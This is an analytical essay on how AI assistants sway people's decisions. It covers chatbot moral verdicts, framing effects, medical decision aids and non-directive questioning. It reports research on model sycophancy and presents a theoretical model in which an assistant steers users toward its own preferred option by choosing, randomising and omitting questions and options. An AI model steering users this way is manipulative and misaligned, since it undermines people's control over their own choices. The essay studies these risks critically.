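The ChatGPT of December 2022 took sides on the trolley problem, but Krügel and colleagues note that by their second experiment it recognised the problem reliably and no longer did so. Later models still often took a side when told to answer only yes or no. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, gave two OpenAI models from 2024 that instruction and sent them the same question 1,000 times each. On the switch version, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly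 evaded the question in the remaining replies. The newer o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time and never said no.

Nearly random influence had become directional. The study covered only two dilemmas, with one wording for each, so it doesn't establish a general trend. But it does show that making a model more consistent can turn influence spread across different answers into directional influence, because a consistent model has to favor one answer.

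Other recent tests suggest that most models now give the same answer when the prompt stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' answers to identical moral questions asked days or weeks apart. A Claude Haiku model gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time. A third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time, changing about one answer in seven.

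Retelling a conflict from another point of view changes a model's verdict more often than repeating the question or making trivial edits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how consistently four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the original post was repeated, a model's verdict changed in 4 to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Verdicts were most likely to flip when the model had blamed nobody, and these cases are probably the closest to a hard personal decision. When the researchers varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before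 the verdict, the verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

If a user doesn't know that how they describe a decision affects the advice they get, that advice is as arbitrary for them as a coin toss. The arbitrariness is harder to notice, though, because asking again in the same words usually produces the same answer.

Training can make a model's verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options while barely reducing its sycophancy. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) rewarded a model for its moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before this training and 6.6% after it, and the model moved from hedged advice toward direct verdicts. But when the two parties to a conflict each told their side, the model agreed with both 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after. This inconsistency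 is sycophancy rather than chance, since the verdict shifts toward whichever party is speaking.

There is less evidence on whether readers would still follow a verdict. Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, published in 2025, reused the answers from December 2022. Participants found Maier and colleagues' chatbot convincing, but it did not change how much they donated. The old result may therefore not apply to current models. It also concerned judgements about a hypothetical trolley problem rather than decisions that affected people's own lives.

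### Is random influence better than directional influence?

One argument for random influence is that nobody gains from it. Krügel and colleagues warn that people's readiness to follow chatbots gives developers considerable power over users' moral judgements. A developer whose model gives random verdicts has no such power, since it can't choose which way the advice sways people.

Random influence also preserves society's variety of opinion. If a million people had asked o1-mini about the switch version and followed its advice, about 992,000 would have pulled the lever. With GPT-4o, 415,000 would have made one choice and 307,000 the other. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's mix of answers resembled the mix that surveys find among people, whereas o1-mini nearly always gave the same answer to a question that divides people. But GPT-4o's answers did not depend on who was asking, so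 the overall mix of views may be right even though each person receives a view unrelated to their own.

A third advantage is that users can detect random verdicts by asking again. Two fresh requests to GPT-4o would have produced one yes and one no about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.415 × 0.307), while two requests to o1-mini would never have done so. Only users who think to ask twice benefit, and Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, doubted that people would discover the inconsistency through ordinary use.

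The main objection is that a random verdict still sways each person without giving them a reason to choose either way. Someone who quits a job because of a random verdict has as little reason to quit as someone who quits because of a biased one. A known bias may even be easier to correct. Suppose users rate their inclination to take a job from 0 to 10. If they know that an assistant raises everyone's rating by one point, they can subtract it. If it raises the rating by a point for half of its users and lowers it by a point for the rest, users who know this still can't tell which way to adjust. They could ignore the reply, but they would then lose any useful information in it.

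A further objection to random advice is that the better direction is sometimes known. Levitt's results, taken at face value, suggest that the people at the margin were too reluctant to change. Advising everyone to change would then have left them happier on average than the coin did, because the coin told half of them to stay put. For important decisions, the difference would be about 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. That is a weak basis for steering everyone towards quitting, given the unusual participants and the wide margins of error. The comparison also treats happiness after six months as the measure of a good decision, which someone who stayed in a marriage for the sake of the children might reject. But if better evidence showed that most people in some situation err in the same direction, random advice would withhold useful help.

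So the case for random influence is strongest where nobody can defend a direction and many people use the same model.

### Nudging and the role of intention

Philosophers and economists have argued about a similar problem since Thaler and Sunstein published *Nudge*. As Bovens (2008) explains in *The Ethics of Nudge*, they defend "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards better choices without forbidding any alternative, for instance by setting a default option. An important part of the defence is that choice architecture, the way options are presented to people, is unavoidable, just as Ivanković and Moles's cafeteria must have some layout. Thaler and Sunstein's supporters can therefore argue that its influence might as well be helpful. Randomising is another option, because it lets a designer avoid choosing the direction of an influence that can't be removed.

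Randomizing the advice removes one objection to nudging but may not remove another. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch's 2010 claim that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". A random push may still have that effect. Hausman and Welch add that nudges threaten liberty as much as open coercion does, insofar as they are attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation. This second objection doesn't apply to a random push, because nobody is attempting to undermine that control.

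Other objections to nudging also rest on intention. Hausman and Welch, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), find something paternalistic in designing policies around people's psychological foibles. Gingerich reports that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees "an element of insult" in nudging. Neither objection applies to a shuffled list, so random influence would be acceptable if these were the only objections.

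A person who follows advice without realising it is random has no more control over their choice than a person who follows advice planned to steer them. The developer also bears some responsibility once it knows what is happening. In December 2022, OpenAI may not have known that ChatGPT would argue both sides of the same question to different people. A developer that has seen such results and changes nothing is closer to negligent than manipulative, because it allows a foreseeable effect that favours neither side.

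Hausman later argued, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, that correcting people's choices requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own "purified" preferences, roughly what the person would want without mistakes in their thinking. But behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options to purify. Without one, it is hard to justify pushing people in any particular direction or, by the same reasoning, to show that a random push gave someone the wrong outcome, though a critic can still object to how the person came to choose.

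### A known coin and a reply that looks considered

A doctor who privately tosses a coin between two treatments, then presents the result as her medical judgement, deceives her patient even if she favours neither treatment. A doctor who enrols the same patient in a clinical trial also leaves the treatment to chance, but with the patient's agreement. Levitt's website resembles the trial because its users gave informed consent, asked for the toss and knew that it contained no information about their lives. The people who read ChatGPT's answers knew, at most, that a chatbot had written them, and nobody told them that other participants were reading the opposite verdict.

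A coin toss and ChatGPT's advice also leave people with different beliefs about their decision. Someone who quits a job after a coin toss knows that the coin gave them no reason to quit. ChatGPT gave an argument for whichever side it took, so a reader could come away with a reason that it would have contradicted in another conversation. In Villiger's account of hard choices, people commit to an option by making a reason their own. If they got that reason by chance, they may feel that they made a considered choice even though the option they committed to was arbitrary.

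Advice seems to sway people even without an argument. In their second experiment, Krügel and colleagues reduced some of the answers to a bare verdict. With ChatGPT named as the source, 77% of people approved of pushing the stranger after a bare verdict in favour and 23% after one against, a gap at least as large as the one with arguments. People did find advice with an argument more plausible, rating it 3.95 out of 6 compared with 3.29 without. The researchers think people facing a dilemma welcome any advice as a way out and look for a justification afterwards. *Justification optional*, the published version, is more cautious, suggesting that advice might offer such a way out.

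Two other findings fit this explanation. Levitt suggests that some of his participants let the coin decide because people regret only what they feel responsible for. Ikeda found that people who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from either an expert or ChatGPT, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Telling users that a verdict is random may therefore not stop them from following it, but it would at least let them decide whether to leave the choice to chance.

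An assistant could do this by asking the model the same question ten times in separate conversations and reporting the split. For the job offer, it might tell the user that six attempts favoured accepting and four favoured declining. This would take ten times the computation, and some users would treat six out of ten as a recommendation. Krügel and colleagues didn't test such a warning. They disclosed only that the adviser was a chatbot, which made almost no difference. With a model as steady as o1-mini was on the switch version, the split would nearly always be ten to zero, and users could easily mistake the model's lean for a clear answer.

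## Presenting several framings, as medical decision aids do

An adviser can describe the same facts in more than one way, hoping that the descriptions offset each other, instead of leaving the direction of influence to chance. Medical researchers have studied the effects of wording for decades. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die.

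| Treatment | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 90 survive, 10 die | 68 survive, 32 die | 34 survive, 66 die |
| Radiation | 100 survive, none die | 77 survive, 23 die | 22 survive, 78 die |

Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years, so the choice depends partly on how someone weighs the coming months against later years. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) recounts that 75% chose surgery when they read the survival figures and 58% did when they read the deaths. The wording therefore determined the choice of at least 17 people in every 100, with the survival figures producing a net shift toward surgery. McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between no deaths and ten feels larger than that between 100 survivors and 90. Both doctors and patients showed the effect.

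Naming the treatments also made surgery more attractive, as did giving life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date. So an adviser who gives both survival and death rates has covered only some of the accurate ways to describe even this simple choice.

It's also not certain that seeing both descriptions helps. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) explains that the theory of rational choice assumes invariance: people's preferences don't depend on how the options are described. In its best-known counterexample, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to gambling on saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble to the certain loss of 400. The reversal persisted even when the same people answered both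 versions. An adviser who gives both framings probably also has to point out that they describe the same facts.

### Framing effects that come from misreading

Misunderstanding may explain part of the effect. Macchi and Zulato gave McNeil's figures to 150 students in Milan and found a much larger shift, with 81.3% choosing surgery after reading the survival figures and 20.0% after reading the deaths. Students of medicine and statistics showed the shift too. Most of those who read the deaths said that something was wrong with the numbers. Some had added them up, not realising that the 66 deaths by five years included the earlier ones, and so counted 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which made radiation look safer in the long run when it was not.

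In a second study, Macchi and Zulato changed the wording so that readers could add the numbers correctly, saying that 10 die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. They report that the framing effect then disappeared, while with the original wording the share choosing surgery still shifted from 64.4% to 22.2%. Only about 45 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a 17-point shift like McNeil's. Two earlier experiments also gave the deaths in each period separately, and the effect survived in only one of them.

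If Macchi and Zulato are right, clearer figures reduce influence because fewer people change their choice when the wording changes. Adding a second framing leaves the confusing sentence in place and may not correct the confusion. An assistant should therefore make each figure easy to read before it considers framing it a second way.

### What decision aids are supposed to do

Decision aids, the most developed form of the technique, are leaflets, videos and programs that set out patients' options, with their benefits and risks. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) call for complete and neutral information because missing information may lead patients to overvalue or undervalue a treatment, and a slanted presentation can trigger biases that affect what they know and ultimately prefer. The original checklist includes giving both survival and death rates and describing the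 good and bad features of each option in equal detail.

Decision aids seem to help. The 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials found that people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests, on a 100-point scale, than people who received usual care. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Consultations in which doctors and patients used an aid together took about a minute and a half longer.

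A good match between choices and values doesn't prove that an aid is free of directional influence. *Cluster randomized controlled trial of decision support for breast cancer chemoprevention, MiCHOICE* (2026) describes a trial at 31 sites for women deciding whether to take a drug to prevent breast cancer. The trial counted a choice as informed if the woman knew enough and her attitude to the drug fitted her decision. This measure doesn't favour either decision, so it suits personal choices. But suppose a frightening description makes a woman dislike the drug and refuse it. Her attitude fits her decision, so the measure counts her choice as informed, even if a calmer description would have led her to like the drug and take it.

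The standards may not catch this either. *Decision Aids* (2015), an experiment on a choice between aspirin and a statin to prevent heart attacks, criticizes the standards of the time for not addressing conscious and unconscious biases. IPDAS does cite avoiding bias as a reason for neutrality, but designers still need to run experiments with readers to find out which presentation leaves them unbiased.

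### The tamoxifen trial

*Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (Ubel, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports such an experiment with 663 women at high risk of breast cancer. The women read an online aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the chance of a first breast cancer but can cause hot flushes and, in rare cases, blood clots or endometrial cancer. Breast cancer experts had reviewed the aid for accuracy and balance, and the researchers had tested it with four focus groups.

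Ubel and colleagues then randomly varied five features of the aid, each with two versions, and used 16 of the 32 possible combinations. In this factorial design, every woman counts in all five comparisons. About half of the women read the risks first and half read the benefits first, and the same women also divided about evenly on each of the other four features. Testing the features one at a time with the same precision would take about five times as many women.

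Women who read about the risks first thought more favourably of tamoxifen than women who read about the benefits first. The information they read last seems to have influenced them more, whereas candidates on a ballot benefit from being listed first. Women who read the risks last also scored higher on knowledge.

The only change in the trial that removed this order effect was also giving women figures on other threats to their health, such as colon cancer and heart attacks. The comparison may have given them a standard for judging whether a risk was large or small, so that they relied less on what they had just read.

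*Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006) reports results for the other features, apparently from the same trial. The results cover the 623 women who finished the survey, whose average age was 59.

| Change to the aid | Effect on the women who saw it |
| --- | --- |
| Risks after benefits | Worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
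| Total risks instead of additional risks | Worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
| Pictographs | Thought both breast cancer and side effects more common, and were less likely to say they would take tamoxifen |
| Figures on other diseases | Showed weaker order effects on several measures, but had less interest in learning more about tamoxifen |
| Rates per 1,000 instead of per 100 | No effect reported |

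A decision aid can frame a drug's risk as total or additional. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 women would get a blood clot without the drug and 8 in 1,000 would get one on it. The aid can give the total risk of 8 in 1,000 or the additional risk of 3 in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but the total makes the drug seem more dangerous because it includes clots that the drug doesn't cause.

The effect of pictographs, which show a risk by colouring some of the people in a grid, is harder to judge. They made both breast cancer and the side effects of the preventive drug seem more likely, and on balance they made women less willing to take it. But in a related experiment, adding pictographs to numbers for additional risk greatly improved comprehension. If the pictographs helped women understand the risks, some of their effect came from information rather than bias, and a designer who dropped them to restore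 the average willingness to take the drug would leave women worse informed.

The figures on other diseases removed one bias but introduced another influence, because women who saw them became less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen. That could be sensible, since someone who learns that a heart attack is a bigger threat may rightly turn her attention there. It could also have steered some women away from a drug that would have suited them. We can't tell whether the change was welcome without knowing what the women valued.

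It's also unclear whether the order changed anyone's decision. According to ABC News' *High-Risk Women May Often Avoid Using Tamoxifen*, only 6% of the women said they were likely to take the drug, and three months later fewer than 1% had started. That is about six women, far too few to compare those who read the risks first with those who read the benefits first. The trial shows that presentation influenced what women thought of the drug, but not how much this matters when almost everyone declines.

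### Framing in chatbot conversations

Chatbots can produce framing effects too, though not reliably. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people answer classic decision problems in a chat, 548 of them in the framing study. Each first had either a simple conversation, with yes/no questions such as whether they liked pop music, or a complex one, in which they had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. The chatbot then presented an unrelated decision in one of two framings.

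Pilli and Nallur report the effects as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. If one percentage is as far above 50% as the other is below it, an *h* of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points. The last two columns convert their results in this way.

| Problem | Framings compared | Shift after a simple conversation | Shift after a complex conversation |
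| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky choice | Outcomes as lives saved or lives lost | 10 points | 36 points |
| Choice of restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 14 points | 7 points |
| Choice of transport | With or without a mention of the environment | 11 points | 28 points |

Only the 36-point and 28-point shifts were statistically significant. The transport problem isn't pure framing either, because mentioning the environment adds a consideration.

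Pilli and Nallur conclude that complex conversations significantly strengthened two of the three effects, but their figures support this less strongly than they claim. For the risky choice after a simple conversation, the reported 95% confidence interval only just includes zero, which normally goes with a p-value of about 0.05, but the reported p-value is 0.39. The intervals seem to be about half as wide as they should be. If they were widened to match the p-values, the differences between simple and complex conversations could be due to chance. The idea is still plausible, because participants found the complex conversations much more demanding (*d* between 0.85 and 1.08), and mental effort increased framing effects in other experiments.

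Another of their problems resembles the job offer. Participants imagined being an assistant professor choosing between two colleges that differed in location, prestige and chances of a permanent post. In some versions, the chatbot told them that they already worked at one of the colleges. This shifted choices towards that college by very roughly 20 to 30 points after both kinds of conversation. An assistant that describes moving as a departure from the user's present life may have a similar effect. It could ask the user to imagine already living in the new city and being offered a job back in their current city that pays 15,000 less. It would still need to mention the user's present situation, because moving house and leaving friends are real drawbacks.

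The user's own framing can also affect the model's answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54,756 questions based on 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one situation, a person wants to bring a small claim against a large chain, and the model has to say what kind of legal issue this is. The facts stay the same, but the question changes. For example, one version asks whether this is a matter for the courts, while another states that it isn't and asks the model to confirm. Other versions add a misleading reason for the wrong answer.

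Kim and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy, because the model reasons from an assumption built into the question. They tested nine openly available models and found that a model could answer most individual questions correctly yet almost never answer every version of the same situation correctly. The second measure is very strict, because a yes/no situation has at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get every version right in only about 6% of situations (0.95⁵⁴). Near-zero consistency therefore doesn't mean framing controls the model's answers. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters.

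These questions had correct answers, which made the errors easy to detect. If a user asks whether they'd be a fool to turn down a job offer, the model may assume that staying would be foolish, and there is no correct answer to check the reply against. A developer could have the model first restate the question neutrally, as a choice between accepting and declining, and then answer that version. This deserves testing, because presenting two framings won't help much if the model chose its facts in response to a loaded question.

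### The job offer in two framings

In the job example, a reply that described only the pay, both as a gain from moving and as a loss from staying, would still be one-sided, because both descriptions give a reason to move.

Balance needs the same treatment for what favours staying, which in this case is mainly the partner's wish.

| Consideration | As a gain | As a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | "If you move, you will earn 15,000 a year more." | "If you stay, you will give up 15,000 a year." |
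| Partner | "If you stay, your partner keeps the home they want." | "If you move, your partner loses the home they want." |

Each row describes one consideration in both framings, and each column describes both considerations in one framing. Covering both considerations can easily be confused with covering both framings. An assistant that describes the pay as a loss and the partner's home as a gain has given one reason for each side, but it has framed only the pay as a loss. If this user gives more weight to losses, the reply pushes them towards the move. Using all four sentences presents each consideration as both a gain and a loss.

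The assistant could also present the pay more simply, by saying that the user would earn 65,000 if they moved and 50,000 if they stayed. This avoids words for gaining and losing. The user will probably still see 65,000 as a rise because they earn 50,000 now, but the assistant's wording doesn't add to that impression.

Suppose a job in another city pays 15,000 a year more, which is a rise of 30%, or 1,250 a month. If rent there is 800 a month higher, 9,600 of the rise goes on rent, leaving 5,400 before tax. This last description makes the job look much less attractive, but it is also the most informative, so the assistant should not give a bare "30% more" equal space for the sake of balance. It should use the figure that best shows what the user could spend, and pair framings only when they are equivalent.

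### From several framings to several views

Framings restate the same facts, but people also disagree about which facts matter. AI researchers use the term Overton pluralism for a reply that covers the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. On the job offer, one view is that a partner's wish nearly settles the matter. Another is that people in a good relationship should support each other's careers, and a third is that a couple can try living apart for a year before deciding.

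A researcher can measure coverage, the share of reasonable views that a reply presents. A reply that presents two out of five covers 40%. Higher coverage gives users more views to choose from and may show them one they hadn't thought of. But coverage is a poor measure of whether a reply steers users towards one view. A reply could cover all five views but give one a warm paragraph and the others a clause each, and most readers might then move towards the first. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. That is hard for public policy, where surveys at least show what people think, and harder for one couple's relationship, which no survey covers.

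### Who chooses the framings

Presenting several framings can slant advice just as a single framing can, because any fact has many accurate descriptions and someone has to choose the two or three that appear. For example, a developer who favoured moving for work could show users two framings of the pay and none of the friendships they'd leave behind.

Defenders can reply that publishing the criteria lets others check the choice. If a developer commits to giving each option's good and bad features in equal detail, an outsider can count the sentences in a sample of replies and object when the counts are uneven, without knowing the right answer for the user. Critics can also object to the rule itself. For instance, equal detail, like strict alternation, would favour the weaker option when most of the good reasons are on one side.

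This reply is partly right, but it fits leaflets better than assistants. Thousands of patients read the same leaflet, so experts can check every sentence before anyone uses it. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so reviewers can check only a sample. Reviewing the text also has limits. In the tamoxifen trial, experts had approved the aid as balanced, but the order of its information still affected what women thought of the drug. A published rule can prevent obvious favouritism. To find the remaining slant, a developer would need to run a similar trial, randomly varying the framing, order and context across consenting users and comparing what they decide.

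If that comparison shows a push, the developer can look for a change that removes it, as the figures on other diseases removed the order effect. This is a better remedy than guessing at a second framing. The developer then has to check that the change reduced the influence rather than spreading it, for example by showing some users both versions several weeks apart.

### Length and reading effort

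Framing everything twice roughly doubles the length of a reply. The four sentences in the table above have 10 words each, so giving both framings takes 40 words instead of 20. With eight considerations, the reply would grow from about 80 words to 160. Someone who reads four words a second would need an extra 20 seconds, which is little time to add to a decision about where to live.

The effort of working out what the sentences mean is a greater drawback. A user who reads about a gain of 15,000 and then a loss of 15,000 may count the money twice if they don't recognise that both refer to the same sum, much as Macchi and Zulato's students added up the same deaths. Stating the pay in two forms could then increase its influence rather than balance it. If Pilli and Nallur are right about the effects of demanding conversations, a long reply full of restatements could also make users more sensitive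 to the next framing.

An assistant can avoid most of this by stating each fact once, in neutral terms, and adding a second framing only when no neutral description is available or the wording seems likely to change the user's mind. For example, a doctor giving survival figures for surgery can state both how many patients live and how many die in one short sentence.

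## Asking open questions, in genetic counselling and in AI assistants

An adviser can avoid framing a decision for people by asking them to describe it in their own words. Genetic counsellors have long tried to work this way. They help people who have an inherited condition or might pass one on, many of whom face decisions that depend on their values, such as whether to have a test during pregnancy. The profession developed after the Second World War, when the memory of eugenics made counsellors wary of telling anyone whether to have children. They took the term "non-directive" from the psychologist Carl Rogers and made the approach a professional norm. A non-directive counsellor explains the facts, asks clients what those facts mean to them and recommends nothing.

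Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, checked whether counsellors followed the norm of non-directiveness by counting three kinds of directive statement in transcripts of more than 100 real consultations. An average consultation contained about six pieces of advice, about six expressions of the counsellor's own view, and one or two remarks that encouraged some of the client's thoughts or feelings over others. Neither the counsellors nor their clients described the consultations as uniformly non-directive. In a survey of American genetic counsellors by Bartels and colleagues (1997), nearly all called non-directiveness important, but about 70% said they were sometimes directive.

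Counting directive statements shows how often counsellors steered, but not whether this changed anyone's decision. It also misses steering that involves no directive statement. The geneticist Angus Clarke argued in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?* (1991) that merely offering a prenatal test implies both that the test is worth having and that an abnormal result would be a reason to consider ending the pregnancy. Even if a counsellor then asks only open questions, such as "How would you feel about knowing?", the clinic has already made the test the subject of the conversation.

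Other critics thought the norm left people without help they wanted. The psychologist Seymour Kessler, who trained genetic counsellors, argued in 1997 that non-directiveness should mean actively helping people reach their own decisions, and that many counsellors lacked the skills for it. Elwyn, Gray and Clarke (2000) proposed shared decision making as a better model for many consultations. In this model, the professional and the client work through the options together, and the professional can offer a view. A client who asks "What would you do?" and hears only "What do you think?" isn't pushed towards an option, but may leave no closer to a decision.

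### Steering a choice with questions alone

AI assistants now ask questions too, often before they answer. An article from Bocconi University in Milan describes an assistant that responds to a request for a restaurant by asking whether the user prefers meat or fish, and somewhere elegant or informal. Each question is reasonable, but together they may determine where the user eats. The article draws on *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of such conversations. In the model, the assistant has its own preferences among the options and doesn't know the user's.

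1. The assistant asks a question that divides the options into groups, such as casual and fine dining.
2. The user gets a sense of how good each group is on average, but not of the individual options in it, and picks the group with the highest average.
3. The assistant divides that group again, and so on until the user picks a group that contains a single option.

Suppose a user can respond to the job offer in four ways, which they would rate out of ten as 9 for asking to work remotely, 6 for accepting, 5 for declining and 2 for asking for more time. The assistant asks, "Do you want to accept, or do something else?" The user compares accepting, at 6, with the average of the other three, 5.3, and accepts. If the assistant had asked, "Do you want to ask for remote work, or do something else?", the user would have compared 9 with 4.3 and chosen remote work. Neither question gives a reason for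 choosing anything, but the user ends up with an option worth 3 points less when asked the first one.

Banchio and colleagues prove that, in this model, the user never ends up with an option worth less than the average of all the options, which is 5.5 here, so no series of questions could lead this user to decline or to ask for more time. But if the assistant knows what the user values, it can use a single question of the form "this, or something else?" to lead the user to either of the other two options.

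The model probably exaggerates the effect for a real job offer, because most people know what declining would mean and don't have to judge it as part of a vague "something else". The model fits better when the assistant introduces unfamiliar options, such as cities the user might move to. The paper is also theoretical and includes no data from users.

Since the assistant doesn't know the user's values, it has to guess which option to ask about first. If it always starts with the same one, it can fail almost completely to steer some users. Banchio and colleagues show that an assistant that randomises its questions can guarantee itself, on average, at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could have gained by knowing the user's values, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, that is a third. Randomising therefore helps the assistant steer, unlike on a ballot, where it protects candidates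 from an unfair order. A user who notices that an assistant varies its questions can't conclude that it has no preferred answer.

Steering by questions can also help the user. The Bocconi article points out that when an assistant's goals match the user's, its questions lead quickly to a good option. In the job example, a well-meaning assistant that knew the four values would ask about remote work first. For a personal decision, however, good intentions aren't enough, because the user's values may not be settled yet.

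Leaving options out gives the assistant still more control. If users don't know what is missing and have nowhere else to go, the assistant in the model does best by presenting only the option it prefers. It gains nothing by hiding options that users can find elsewhere. Someone who has never thought of asking to work remotely is like the users who don't know what is missing, and an open question won't help them think of it.

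### Trusting the answer that follows a question

Questions can also change how carefully people check the answer they get afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, including choosing a flat, buying a car and planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one matter of taste. When buying a smart lock, for example, the user needed it installed within a week but could choose whether to install it themselves.

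The researchers wrote 18 clarifying questions, one for each part of each decision. Every question offered two answers, each with a benefit and a drawback, and had no single correct answer. Half the participants answered two questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Everyone worked through three decisions. One of the three replies met all the requirements and the other two each broke one, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

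| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied, and they asked for changes to suit their tastes after 11% of replies, compared with 19% in the other group. But acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and by 13 for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept any reply without making them noticeably better at telling good replies from bad. Participants accepted 60% of faulty replies when the assistant had asked about the faulty part, and 43% when it hadn't. In the smart lock example, a user who had said they wanted to install the lock themselves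 could see that the reply respected this, and might not check the delivery date.

Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of this came from being asked and how much from getting a reply that matched the user's stated tastes. The purchases were also imaginary, so participants had less reason to check than someone about to move house. Still, if a model leans towards recommending the job, asking the user two thoughtful questions about their priorities could make them less likely to notice that the recommendation doesn't follow from their answers.

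Questions that prompt people to examine a claim can have the opposite effect. In *Don't just tell me, ask me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had an AI system phrase its explanations as questions, and people judged whether arguments were logical more accurately than when the system simply explained. Zheng and colleagues suggest following a reply with such questions, for example by asking the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. When someone is deciding on a job offer, though, a question that raises doubt about one option pushes them towards the other, and no test of logic can show whether the doubt was deserved.

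### Questions before or alongside an answer

People often like assistants that ask questions before they answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which people discussed their own health concerns with AI assistants. In the first, ten people tried one assistant that answered immediately and another that first asked four to ten questions. Eight preferred the one that asked first. One said it was closer to talking to a doctor, and another was relieved not to have to work out how much to tell it.

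In the second study, the questions appeared at varying places in longer replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions. Where an open question appears therefore matters as much as how neutral it is, because it has little effect if the user reads past it.

For the largest study, with 130 people, the researchers stopped withholding answers. Their assistant put its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another. Participants compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that asked clarifying questions in 8% of its first replies. Participants found the new assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but on average they had no preference about which to use next time. The two assistants differed in layout as well as in how much they asked, so the study doesn't isolate the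 effect of the questions.

These ratings measure what people liked, and none of the studies tracked their later decisions or health. Most conversations were about the cause of a symptom, where the answer to a question such as "Have you had any recent infections?" rules out some possible causes. A question about a job offer may instead help the user work out what they want, or it may draw their attention to one side of the decision.

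### Neutral questions about real decisions

Reflecti-Mate, an assistant from Delft University of Technology, only asks questions. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant with 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship, have a child or move to another city. Participants first wrote down their thoughts without help, then answered questions from either Reflecti-Mate or a simpler assistant for at least ten turns.

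Both assistants used the same language model. The developers told the simpler one to ask short, neutral, non-leading questions that introduced no new viewpoints and helped people draw on "head, heart, and gut". Reflecti-Mate had similar goals but also tracked what each person had covered, sorting their thoughts into three categories: internal (feelings and values), external (practical constraints and other people's opinions) and experiential (lessons from the past). It scored each category by adding the number of thoughts in it to the number of times the person had expanded on them.

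Suppose someone with a job offer has mentioned four external matters and expanded on them three times (a score of 7), mentioned two feelings and expanded once (3), and mentioned one past experience without expanding on it (1). Reflecti-Mate would sometimes ask the person to say more about something they had already mentioned. When it asked for new thoughts, it would ask about the category with the lowest score, for example what experiences the person had had that related to the decision.

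The simpler assistant was instructed to be neutral, but its questions still influenced its users. They wrote in more analytical language (*d* = 0.51) and less emotional language (*d* = 0.35) than people who used Reflecti-Mate. Even those who began with mostly emotional or intuitive language became more analytical. Even if no individual question suggested an answer, over ten turns the questions moved people towards the same way of writing about their decisions, and perhaps of thinking about them.

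Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that Reflecti-Mate, by contrast, preserved each person's style, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among people who started with mostly emotional language, the reported drop in that language was the same with both assistants, and among those who started with mostly intuitive language, it was slightly larger with Reflecti-Mate. Some of the drop was probably due to chance, because people whose first text is unusually emotional tend to write a less emotional second one whatever they are asked. A third group that kept writing without an assistant would have shown how much each assistant changed people's language.

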